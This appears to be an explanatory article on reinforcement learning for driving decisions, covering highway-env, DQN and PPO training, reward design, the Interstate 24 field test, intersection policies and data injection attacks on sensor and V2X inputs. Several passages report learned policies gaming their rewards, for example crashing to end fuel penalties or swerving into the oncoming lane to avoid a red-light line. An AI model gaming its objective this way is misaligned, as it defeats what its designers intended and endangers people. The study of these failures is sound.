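# Reinforcement learning for driving decisions: safety and robustness to data injection attacks

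## Driving decisions as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Researchers have applied it to automated driving for about a decade, often to train the part of the vehicle that decides how fast to go, when to change lanes and when to enter a junction. That part gets all its information about the road from sensor readings and radio messages, so anyone who can falsify those can influence how the car drives.

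*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues, 2018) models a car following another on a straight road. The follower steadily adjusts its speed towards its estimate of the leader's speed. The estimate is a weighted average of four sources: a camera, a radar, a roadside sensor and the leader's V2X message (a radio report of position, speed or acceleration from another vehicle or a roadside unit). Suppose the leader drives at 20 m/s, the follower gives half the weight to the leader's message, and an attacker adds 1 m/s to the speed in that message. The follower then estimates the leader's speed as 20.5 m/s and settles at that speed, so the gap shrinks by half a metre every second and a 20-metre gap closes in 40 seconds.

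The 40 seconds is only illustrative, because this speed rule ignores distance and a real car would probably detect the shrinking gap on its radar, unless the attacker had falsified that too. But the direction of the effect is right. When the simulated attacker could shift all four sources at once, each by at most 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, the spacing ended up nearly 10 metres away from its safe value. To counter this, Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest feeding the spacing error back into the speed rule.

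### Where the decision module sits

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) splits the flow of information through a self-driving car into perception, planning and control. Perception uses camera images and radar or lidar returns to identify objects and their positions and speeds. Control turns a chosen manoeuvre into steering, throttle and brake signals. Planning comes between them and ranges from choosing a route to working out the car's path over the next few seconds.

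Designers can apply reinforcement learning at several levels of planning. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, found that on multi-lane roads many designs choose from a small set of actions, which are to keep the lane, change left or change right, and sometimes to speed up or slow down. At intersections the options may be to wait, pass or yield. Other designs output a steering angle and an acceleration directly, and "end-to-end" designs produce those commands from raw sensor data. Choosing from a small set of actions is practical because an engineer can read the decision and a conventional controller does the steering. It also leaves the policy, the learned rule that picks the action, dependent on a fairly short list of numbers that other components supply.

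### One highway, in numbers

The open-source package highway-env contains small driving simulations. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page lists the default settings for its best-known task. The policy controls one car on a four-lane highway with 50 others and makes one decision per second. An episode, meaning one simulated drive, lasts 40 seconds or until the car crashes.

The *state* consists of the positions and speeds of all 51 vehicles and how each of the other drivers tends to behave, which together determine what happens next. The *observation* is what the policy receives. By default it is a table of 25 numbers, with five rows and five columns. The first row describes the car itself and the rest describe nearby vehicles. The columns hold a flag for whether the row describes a real vehicle, two coordinates and two speeds. The software scales these numbers, and the Farama Foundation's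 *Observations* page gives an example in which 100 metres and 20 m/s each correspond to 1. With that scaling, a car 8 metres ahead, 4 metres to the side and 1.5 m/s slower appears as 0.08, 0.04 and −0.075.

The *action* is one of five: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, or make no change. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page, the action only sets a target lane and a target speed, which low-level controllers then follow.

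After each action comes a *reward*. The Farama Foundation's source code for this task amounts to

$$r = \frac{0.4\,u + 0.1\,\ell - c + 1}{1.5}$$

where $u$ runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, $\ell$ runs from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost, and $c$ is 1 if the car has crashed and 0 otherwise. (Off the road the reward is zero.) Driving at 25 m/s in the right-hand lane earns 0.87 per second. The added 1 and the division by 1.5 keep the reward between 0 and 1, and there is a reason for this beyond tidiness. If rewards could go negative, the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page warns, a policy with no good options might learn to crash early to stop the losses.

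The policy's aim is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. States, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and the discount factor together form a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

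Suppose the car is in the right-hand lane behind a slower vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. Staying there gives a reward of 0.73 per second, while moving one lane to the left and driving at 25 m/s gives 0.84. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a full episode ahead, the returns are about 7.2 and 8.3, so the lane change has the higher Q-value, provided it succeeds. If it ends in an immediate crash, the return is only about 0.2. The lane change therefore has the higher expected return as long as the probability of a crash is below roughly 13%, a threshold that hardly changes with the discount factor.

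That number is alarming, even though it comes from a research package's default weights, which nobody proposes for a real car. The arithmetic shows that a policy can maximise its return and still drive in a way no passenger would accept. The package's developers say that choosing a reward that yields realistic driving is a challenging problem, which they do not try to solve. They deliberately leave out any reward for keeping a safe distance, but expect the policy to learn to do so anyway because the car in front might brake at any time.

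### What the policy cannot see

The highway policy observes only part of the state. By default, its table leaves out the vehicles behind it and the destinations of the others, and covers only a few neighbours out of 50. On real roads, a policy may also be unable to observe a pedestrian behind a van, ice under the tyres, or a driver's intention to turn without signalling. This situation is called a *partially observable* Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and the probability of each one, given the true state and the last action.

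Whether a driving policy works at all can depend on quantities it cannot observe. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in traffic made up of copies of themselves. For each simulated car, they varied the tyre friction and, by up to 10% above or below nominal, how strongly the car responded to steering and to acceleration commands. The policy did not observe these values. Policies trained without the variation in steering and acceleration response made no meaningful progress in a more realistic simulator, because they steered too much or too little.

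Designers can fill some of the gaps by giving the policy a memory of recent observations, or by adding V2X messages from vehicles beyond the range of the car's own sensors. A message is useful precisely when the car cannot see something for itself, but that is also when the car has the least information to check the message against.

### Two families of method, and why they learn in simulators

A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every available action, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. In training, each estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The method has to compare all the actions, so it suits small sets of actions like the five above. *Actor-critic* methods train two networks, an actor that produces the action and a critic that estimates its value, and the action can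 be a continuous quantity such as a precise amount of braking. The three relevant here are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update to the policy small; soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and encourages some randomness; and TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. A false input should also affect the two families differently. It changes a DQN's decision only if it changes which Q-value is largest, in which case the car switches abruptly to another action, whereas a continuous command will more often drift.

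Either way, the learner has to make mistakes to improve, and it needs an enormous amount of practice. Sisask and colleagues trained two policies, one on 57 years of simulated driving and the other on 630 years, each in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. No test fleet could supply that much driving, and the early part would consist largely of crashes.

Simulators trade realism against speed. SUMO, a traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), models each vehicle explicitly and gives it its own route, according to DLR's *SUMO at a Glance*, but it focuses more on traffic flow through a road network than on what a camera would record. highway-env is smaller still, and the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists ten tasks for it, including merging and crossing an intersection without traffic lights. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a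 simulator of the same name that models urban streets with configurable sensors and weather, but it is slow enough to make training on centuries of simulated driving impractical. The choice of simulator also affects which attacks researchers can study, since a false input is typically a changed number in SUMO but can be a changed image in CARLA.

A policy learns the simulator's rules, including unintended ones. In the simulator that Sisask and colleagues used for training, a red light was a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for touching it. Without any attacker involved, their policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and go round the line. When they tested it in CARLA and inspected 110 red-light violations, about 16% were of this sort.

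### What counts as data injection

Write $o_t$ for the observation the policy should receive at time $t$. In a *data injection attack* it receives

$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t + \delta_t$$

instead, where $\delta_t$ is an error that the attacker has chosen. The policy picks its action from $\tilde{o}_t$, but the action takes effect in the true state, which the attacker has not touched. The altered action then changes the next state, so a small error can build up over time, as the half-metre per second did in the car-following case.

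Studies normally limit the attacker in two ways. The *perturbation bound*, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any one input. The *attack budget* is the number of time steps in an episode at which the attacker may interfere. In their car-following model, Ferdowsi and colleagues set a separate bound for each source because an absurd speed would reveal the attack and because radar and radio messages are not equally easy to alter. Bounds in scaled units must be converted to physical units to be interpreted. In the highway example, $\epsilon = 0.05$ allows an error of 5 metres in position or 1 m/s in speed. It does not allow the attacker to add a fake car, which requires changing a row's flag from 0 to 1.

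Random noise also adds an error to the observation, but an attack can do more damage than noise of the same size because its errors can all point in the same direction. In the car-following case, suppose the speed estimate carries a fresh random error each second, averaging zero and typically 0.5 m/s in size. Over 40 seconds the errors largely cancel, and the gap drifts by about 3 metres in one direction or the other ($0.5 \times \sqrt{40}$). An injected error of the same size that always points the same way moves the gap by 20 metres. Protection against noise can even help the attacker. The leader's radio message was the least noisy of the four sources in the simulations, so a follower designed only to handle noise would give it the most weight. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for weighting noisy measurements, had a larger spacing error under attack than a learned weighting did, even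 though the filter was given the noise statistics in advance.

Other attacks do not falsify the observations the policy receives while driving. An attacker with access to the link between the policy and the controllers could change "slower" to "faster" after the policy had chosen correctly. Improving the policy would not help much, so the link itself needs protection. An attacker could also corrupt the rewards or observations during training to produce a faulty policy. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. A data injection attack instead falsifies observations while the trained policy is driving, and the training may have been clean. Painting a pattern on the road to mislead the policy is a borderline case, because the camera records the paint accurately but the pattern is still designed to deceive.

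Researchers have known since 2017 that neural-network policies are open to such errors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, credit Huang and colleagues with the first demonstration, on video games. Changes to the image too small for a person to notice made a DQN playing Pong do nothing when it should have moved its paddle down. It is less clear whether a car on a road is as fragile. Demontis and colleagues found that most published attacks on driving were carried out in simulators, that few studies involved an actual car, and that most left out ordinary complications such as sensor noise, delay and weather.

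An evaluation of a learned driving policy has to test whether the policy is safe when its inputs are true and whether it stays safe when some of them are false. The usual measures are the *success rate*, the share of test episodes in which the car completes the manoeuvre without a crash, and the *collision rate*, the share that end in a crash. Both are needed because a car that never enters the intersection will have no collisions there, but it will also never complete the manoeuvre. Both also have to be measured with and without the attack. A collision rate that rises from 0 to 8% under attack shows that the attack is the problem, whereas a rise from 7% to 8% shows that the policy was already unsafe without it.

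## How a deep Q-network learns speed and lane changes

At the start of training, a deep Q-network's estimates of the Q-values are close to random. Training can improve them because correct Q-values have to satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state one decision later, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the traffic might do in between. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between the two sides of this equation in situations the car has encountered.

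### The training loop

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018), in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to train a DQN to choose speed and lane changes. Their DQN controlled a 16.5-metre lorry and trailer on a simulated three-lane highway.

The lorry has to explore, because it can only learn the value of overtaking by sometimes overtaking when another action looks better. During training, it took a random action with a probability called the exploration rate, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. The rate started at 1, so every action was random at first, and fell steadily to 0.1 over 500,000 decisions.

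After each decision, the program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a *replay memory*, which in this case held 500,000 records. It then draws 32 records at random and uses them to make one small adjustment to the network. Random draws mix old situations with new ones and let the program learn from the same crash many times. Learning from the records in order would work badly, because one second of highway driving looks much like the next and the network would keep adjusting to the most recent road conditions.

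For each record drawn, the program computes a *temporal-difference target*:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the *target network*, a frozen copy of the network in training. Hoel and colleagues updated the copy every 30,000 iterations. Without a frozen copy, each change to $\theta$ would also change the target, and the estimates could keep pushing each other up. The loss is the squared difference between the target and the current estimate, $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$, averaged over the 32 records, and the program changes $\theta$ in the direction that reduces it.

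Suppose the network currently values "keep lane" at 8.0. The car keeps its lane and receives a reward of 0.9, the discount factor is 0.95, and the best action in the next state has a value of 8.4. The target is then

$$y = 0.9 + 0.95 \times 8.4 = 8.88$$

so the estimate was 0.88 too low and the loss is about 0.77. If the values sat in a simple table, a step size of 0.1 would move the entry a tenth of the way, from 8.0 to 8.088, and ten such steps towards the same target would bring it to about 8.57. A neural network has no separate entry to change. Raising the value of "keep lane" here also raises it in situations that look similar, which is how a DQN can cope with traffic it has never seen before, and also how it can be wrong about it.

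A crash ends the episode, so there is no next state and the target is the reward alone. With the crash penalty of −10 that Hoel and colleagues used, the error in the example would be −18. They limited the error to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so in the table version a single crash lowers the value only from 8.0 to 7.9. The agent therefore needs many crashes, or many replays of the same one, to learn that an action is dangerous.

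They also left the last record of every successful episode out of the memory, so that the network learned values for a highway with no end. Each episode stopped after 800 metres, and a network that learned this would assign almost no value to any situation near the finish.

### Why taking the maximum is too optimistic

The target contains a maximum over estimates that have errors, and the maximum tends to select the action whose value is most overestimated. In the example, suppose all five actions in the next state are truly worth 8.4, but each estimate is off by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5. The highest estimate will average about 8.73, which makes the target 9.20 instead of 8.88. That inflated value then feeds into the target for the previous state, and so on back through earlier states.

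Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that, in practice, overestimation errors differ between states and actions. They can therefore change the ranking of actions, whereas an equal error in every value would leave the ranking intact and do no harm. In their illustrations, the errors were larger where training examples were sparse. On a highway, examples would presumably be sparse for unusual traffic situations, where a wrong lane change can do the most harm.

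Their remedy, *double DQN*, splits the maximum into two jobs. The network in training chooses the next action and the frozen copy supplies its value:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

Suppose the frozen copy values "change left" at 8.4 and "keep lane" at 8.1, while the network in training values "keep lane" slightly above "change left". Ordinary DQN computes the target from the frozen copy's highest value, 8.4. Double DQN instead uses 8.1, the frozen copy's value for the action the network in training rates highest, which lowers the target from 8.88 to about 8.60. With Double DQN, an action inflates the target only if both networks overestimate its value.

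On six Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the networks' estimates with the returns that the trained policies earned. DQN's estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly so, and in the worst cases the game scores fell as the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual returns. It only partly corrects the overestimation, because the frozen copy is an older version of the same network and shares many of its errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still describes it as a partial fix. Double DQN is very easy to add, though, and Hoel and colleagues used it for their lorry.

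### Inputs, actions and rewards on a highway

The lorry's network had 27 inputs. Three described its own speed and whether there was a lane to its left and right. The other 24 gave the relative position, relative speed and lane of each of eight surrounding vehicles. This is close to the table of 25 numbers in highway-env, and most highway studies since have used some variant of it.

Hoel and colleagues trained two versions of the policy. One decided only whether to stay in lane, move left or move right, while a conventional formula controlled the speed. The other chose from six actions: keep the current speed, brake gently (2 m/s²), brake fully (9 m/s²), accelerate (2 m/s²), or change lane in either direction. Both made one decision per second and a lane change took two to three seconds, so the policy could reverse a lane change halfway through.

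Each second, the agent received a reward equal to the distance it covered divided by 25 metres, the most it could cover at top speed. It received a penalty of 10 for crashing or leaving the road, either of which ended the episode. Coming within one car length (4.8 metres) of another vehicle also carried a penalty of 10, but the episode continued. Choosing a lane change carried a penalty of 1.

These weights determine when overtaking pays. Behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s the lorry earns 0.8 per second, and in a free lane it earns 1.0. If it can keep that advantage indefinitely, the discounted gain is $0.2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at the discount factor of 0.99 used here. That easily covers the charge of 1, and in fact overtaking pays whenever the vehicle ahead is more than 0.25 m/s below top speed. Now lower the discount factor to 0.9, which is the value in the DQN baseline of *SARAD* (2026),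 a highway-env study. The vehicle ahead then has to be at least 2.5 m/s slower. If the charge for a lane change also rises from 1 to 3, the difference has to be 7.5 m/s, and a policy that maximises its return will sit behind a vehicle doing 65 km/h on an empty highway. Nobody would have told it never to overtake. (This assumes the next lane is clear and stays clear.)

When Hoel and colleagues removed the lane-change penalty entirely, the policy kept selecting lane changes in alternating directions, and the vehicle drove between two lanes.

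Similar arithmetic explains why a policy might tailgate. Closing the gap to the vehicle ahead from 30 metres to 5 gains 25 metres once, which earns one point of reward. The near-collision penalty does not yet apply at 5 metres, although at 20 m/s that gap is only a quarter of a second. A crash would lose 10 points plus all future reward, a total of about 90 points with a discount factor of 0.99 or 18 with 0.9. Tailgating therefore increases expected reward if it raises the probability of a crash by less than roughly 1 percentage point with the higher discount factor, or about 5 with the lower. The policy learns to keep its distance mainly by experiencing vehicles ahead braking hard, so Hoel and colleagues made sudden speed changes more frequent in the simulated traffic than in real traffic. With calmer simulated traffic, the same reward could have produced a policy that tailgates.

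Engineers preparing controllers for real cars have had the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) lists five successive designs of a speed controller meant to save fuel by smoothing traffic. The first design's reward consisted only of penalties for fuel use and acceleration, and the policy learned to crash the simulated cars because that ended the penalties. Adding a constant positive reward and a penalty for gaps outside an allowed range did not stop the crashes. They stopped in the third design, which also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind, looked further ahead and gave the policy the recent speeds of the car in front. But the car then always kept the largest gap permitted, until an additional small penalty on the gap produced reasonable following distances.

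### The early highway results

Hoel and colleagues used two standard formulas from traffic research as a baseline. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets the acceleration from the car's speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. MOBIL changes lane when that would let the car accelerate more, provided the vehicle behind in the new lane would not have to brake harder than 4 m/s². The *performance index* is the fraction of the 800 metres completed, multiplied by the ratio of the policy's average speed to the baseline's. A value above 1 means the policy did better than the baseline.

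The policy that only chose lanes finished every test episode without a collision and scored 1.01, about the same as MOBIL. The policy that also controlled speed had no collisions either and scored 1.10. Hoel and colleagues conclude that speed and lane decisions should not be fully separated. That may well be right, but some of the 10% gain may simply come from harder acceleration, since the policy could accelerate at 2 m/s² and the baseline at no more than 0.7 m/s².

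Performance depended on the network's internal layout. The successful versions processed the three numbers for each neighbouring vehicle with the same weights and then combined the results, so the order of the vehicles in the input made no difference. With an ordinary fully connected network, the speed-and-lane policy crashed in 14% of episodes, and training it for 20 million iterations instead of 3 million did not help.

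After 100,000 iterations, the lane-only policy already had a perfect safety record because it had learned never to change lane. It was slower than the baseline until around 600,000 iterations, by which point it had learned when overtaking was safe. The speed-and-lane policy at first accelerated most of the time and ran into the vehicles ahead, and it needed about 400,000 iterations to stop crashing.

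Each evaluation covered 1,000 random episodes of 800 metres, or 800 km of driving. Zero crashes over that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate of one crash every 270 km, which would be unacceptable on a real road. The simulated vehicles braked more harshly than normal traffic, but they never changed lane and so never cut in, which made the task easier.

Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, trained a DQN on only 13 continuous inputs. It learned to change lanes to stay as close as possible to a desired speed on simulated highways with any number of lanes. A formal safety check removed unsafe actions before the policy could choose them. The policy learned the task without causing a collision and outperformed a complex rule-based agent. The absence of collisions was largely due to the safety check,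 so the result shows that a DQN can drive sensibly within safe limits, but not that it would learn those limits on its own.

### Is DQN still competitive?

In most recent comparisons on highway tasks, DQN performs worse than PPO, though the choice of inputs often matters more than the choice between the two algorithms. DQN is now used mainly as the standard baseline. For example, all three baselines in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) are versions of DQN.

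A plain DQN still looks respectable on an easy task. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, 2025) trained one for 6,000 episodes in highway-env. Before any attack, it had a collision rate of 3% on the highway and 1% when merging, over 100 test episodes each. If the episodes had the package's default limit of 40 seconds, the highway rate amounts to a crash about every 22 minutes.

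DQN can also outperform an actor-critic method. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (Zhang, Azad and colleagues, 2023) compared it with DDPG, an older actor-critic method on which TD3 builds. DDPG was trained for six times as many steps, but DQN earned an average reward of 310 out of a theoretical maximum of 450, while DDPG earned 232, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defenses for Automated and Connected Vehicles* (Zhang, 2024). However, DDPG had a considerably harder task, because it had to produce steering and acceleration directly, whereas DQN chose among five manoeuvres that ordinary controllers then carried out.

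DQNs have done worse in harder traffic. In *LA-RL* (2025), a DQN had an exceptionally low success rate on a three-lane highway at every traffic density. It mostly drove fast until it hit the vehicle in front or crashed in an aggressive lane change. A version of PPO with an attention mechanism, which weights the neighbouring vehicles by relevance, reached a 94% success rate in light traffic, but its low average speed suggests that it mainly followed the car ahead instead of overtaking. The lorry policies showed the same two behaviours early in training and then moved past them, whereas the *LA-RL* policies still showed them at the end of training.

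PPO also performed best in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), where a car had to join a convoy of automated vehicles among human drivers. PPO had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions, and double DQN had fewer collisions than DQN. Training for one million decisions took 12.1 hours with PPO, 18.9 with double DQN and 46.8 with DQN.

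*A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (2025) has the most useful comparison because it varied the algorithm and the inputs separately. A2C in the table is another actor-critic method.

| Method and inputs | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 46.5% | 53.3% |
| A2C | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| PPO, current vehicle data only | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| PPO, with an image added | 63.8% | 34.0% |
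| PPO, with predicted motion added | 76.4% | 22.7% |
| PPO, with both added | 87.8% | 10.5% |

Without the extra inputs, the three algorithms have success rates within about a percentage point of each other. Adding predictions of how other vehicles will move raised PPO's success rate by nearly 29 points. The paper's headline result compares PPO with the extra inputs to DQN without them, so it mostly measures the effect of the inputs. Because the paper does not test DQN with the extra inputs, its results don't show how much of PPO's final lead comes from the algorithm itself.

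The evidence on SAC is thin and contradictory. *RoAd-RL* (2026) lists a reward of 163.5 for SAC on highway-env's highway task, against 28.1 for PPO and 19.1 for DQN. But with the default reward and duration, an episode can earn at most 40, so SAC must have used different settings, presumably the continuous-control version of the task, and its score cannot be compared with the other two. The literature review in *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead reports that SAC trained more slowly than PPO and reached a lower peak reward when several automated vehicles had to avoid colliding. It adds that PPO trains less efficiently on long highway drives.

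For driving decisions with only a few discrete manoeuvres, a developer today would probably start with PPO, though double DQN with good inputs would do nearly as well. Attack studies still often use DQN, more for convenience than for performance, because its decision depends on a short list of values that a researcher can inspect.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of a learned speed controller used PPO. In November 2022, Jang and colleagues ran it on 100 Nissan Rogues during the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville (journal version published in 2025). They wanted to damp stop-and-go waves, which are jams that form in dense traffic for no visible reason, by having some cars avoid the abrupt braking and accelerating that makes the waves grow. The policy controlled only speed and following distance.

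The controller received the car's speed, a flag for whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres, the current cruise-control settings, and some history of the car's recent motion. Unlike earlier designs, it did not receive the distance to the car ahead or that car's speed. Leaving these out allowed it to run on nearly 100 cars instead of only a few. The remaining input was a target speed from a central server, which computed it from commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 metres. Below 60 mph, the controller also received the targets for points up to a kilometre ahead.

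The policy could change only two settings of the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the following gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). The cruise control still used its own sensors to keep its distance. The engineers also restricted the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and never below 20 or above 73 mph. At 40 mph, the policy could set any maximum from 25 to 45 mph. This restriction prevents sudden jumps but not a gradual drift, because the permitted range moves with the car's speed. A server that kept sending low targets, through a fault or an attack, could probably slow the car towards 20 mph.

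The server failed during the week, although no one attacked it. On Monday, when most of the fleet was running ordinary cruise control, a few trial cars received only default values from the server. On Wednesday, with more than 80 cars under learned control, it was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day when all 100 cars ran with the problem fixed.

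Along 4.2 miles of road, 276 pole-mounted cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. Jang and colleagues compared how other vehicles behaved at different distances behind a controlled car, because they could not know what the traffic would have done without their cars and considered different days too dissimilar to compare for energy use. Speeds varied less and estimated fuel consumption was lower close behind a controlled car than further back. In Friday's slower traffic, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% lower within 300 metres of a controlled car (10.23) than between 300 and 600 metres (14.40).

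This is suggestive, and Jang and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. Traffic close behind the controlled cars was also slower on average, and slower cars tend to burn less fuel per second even when no wave has been smoothed. The fuel figures come from vehicle models applied to the camera data, not from fuel gauges. In simulation, the same controller improved fuel economy by about 9% when it drove 4% of the cars. A figure of 15–20% energy savings around the controlled cars appears elsewhere, including in brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a Berkeley blog post, but the paper's field results contain no such percentage.

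The test also does not establish that learning was necessary. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes an open-highway experiment in which a single car followed a hand-written rule. The variance of speeds over the 1.4 km behind the car was half the variance in front of it.

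## How agents learn to cross intersections

On Interstate 24, all the traffic near a controlled car was moving in the same direction, and a mistake usually caused a gap to shrink over several seconds. At an intersection, other vehicles cross the car's path, and buildings and parked lorries hide some of them. An approaching driver may yield, turn off or carry straight on, and the car has to predict which from the vehicle's position and speed. The obvious reward at an intersection also comes only once, after the car has crossed or crashed, whereas a highway policy is rewarded every second for its speed.

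### When to go

Suppose a car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and has to travel 16 metres to clear the traffic lanes, which takes four seconds. The nearest approaching vehicle is 100 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. If the car leaves now, that vehicle is still 20 metres away when the car clears the lanes. If it leaves one second later, the two meet. A few seconds after that, the vehicle has passed and it is safe to set off again. The outcome therefore depends mostly on when the car sets off, since stopping halfway is rarely a good option. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about left turns across oncoming traffic, where the high-risk moments typically fall within the few seconds of crossing.

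In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) trained DQNs in SUMO on five manoeuvres, from a right turn to crossing a busy six-lane road. One network chose only between "wait" and "go", and after "go" the car drove through with no further decisions. Another controlled speed all the way across by choosing to accelerate, brake or hold steady. In both cases the car followed a given path.

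The baseline was a time-to-collision rule. The car sets off only if no other vehicle, continuing at its present speed, would reach the car's path within a set time. For each manoeuvre, Isele and colleagues chose the shortest time that produced no collisions, so the rule's perfect safety record follows from how they set it.

On the simple left turn, all three methods succeeded in at least 99.7% of 10,000 trials. The rule took 7.0 seconds on average and the two networks about 5.3. On the six-lane crossing, the rule succeeded in only 39% of trials because it kept waiting for the road to clear and ran out of its 20 seconds. Speed control succeeded in 83% and crashed in 1.4%, while wait-or-go succeeded in 98.5% and crashed in 0.8%. Wait-or-go, which has the simplest set of actions, also needed only 250,000 training simulations instead of a million. A likely reason is that nothing the policy does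 after "go" can affect the result, so the late reward can be credited directly to that decision.

The learned timing did not carry over well to other roads. In a separate test with shorter training, a wait-or-go policy trained on the simple left turn succeeded in 96% of trials on that turn, 76% on a left turn across two lanes, and 61% on the six-lane crossing.

### Blocked views

Waiting does not help a car that cannot see the road from where it is. In a second experiment, Isele and colleagues placed obstacles 30, 60 or 90 metres long beside the road, doubled the traffic density and prevented other vehicles from braking. They also added a third action set, "creep and go", which let the car wait, edge forward or commit to crossing. The table gives success and collision rates. The remaining trials exceeded the time limit, which was 60 seconds in this experiment.

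| Method | 30 m obstacle | 60 m obstacle | 90 m obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule, with creeping | 84.1% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 0.0% | 87.6% / 0.0% |
| DQN, wait or go | 70.7% / 29.2% | 57.2% / 36.7% | 26.3% / 27.9% |
| DQN, creep and go | 92.8% / 7.1% | 92.9% / 7.1% | 96.3% / 3.7% |
| DQN, speed control | 92.6% / 7.3% | 88.9% / 11.1% | 86.2% / 13.8% |

The wait-or-go policy was nearly perfect with a clear view but crashed in more than a quarter of trials without one. Creeping forward prevented most of these crashes, and the network learned when to creep without being programmed to. Creep-and-go has the highest success rate in the table. The rule would still be preferable on a real road, because it fails by waiting too long, while creep-and-go crashes once in every 14 turns, which no one would accept.

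The reward partly explains this. It was +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Each extra second of waiting therefore lowers the total reward by 0.05, while crashing instead of succeeding lowers it by 11. Ignoring discounting, an extra second of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a crash by more than about half a percentage point. In the first experiment, if a policy's only alternative was to wait the full 20 seconds, it would do better to go whenever the probability of a crash was below about 16%.

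Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of calculation into a general check. They find the crash probability at which driving and staying put have the same expected return, and compare it with the risk people accept. They applied the check to published driving rewards, including the one above. Even under the most risk-averse of these, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers would score at least as well as staying put.

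*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward that penalises only collisions scores a near-collision the same as a safe drive. Isele and colleagues found that one of their trained policies had learned to pull out very close behind passing cars. They thought this strategy useful in dense traffic, but warned that taking it too far could disrupt other drivers.

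### Splitting a busy scene into small ones

A policy for one oncoming car is fairly easy to train, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of cars and pedestrians. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN on a scene with one other car and one pedestrian, then reused it for crowded scenes. The policy chose among accelerations of −4, −2, 0 and 2 m/s².

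In a crowded scene, the program forms every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, so four cars, three pedestrians and a parked lorry make 12 small scenes. It asks the network for the value of each action in each of them and keeps the lowest:

$$Q(b,a) = \min_i Q(b_i,a)$$

Here $b_i$ is the car's estimate of what is happening in small scene $i$, including what might be behind an obstacle. Suppose "go" is worth 0.9 in one scene and 0.3 in another, while "wait" is worth 0.6 and 0.5. The minimum is 0.3 for "go" and 0.5 for "wait", so the car waits. Adding the values would give 1.2 for "go" and 1.1 for "wait", so the car would go.

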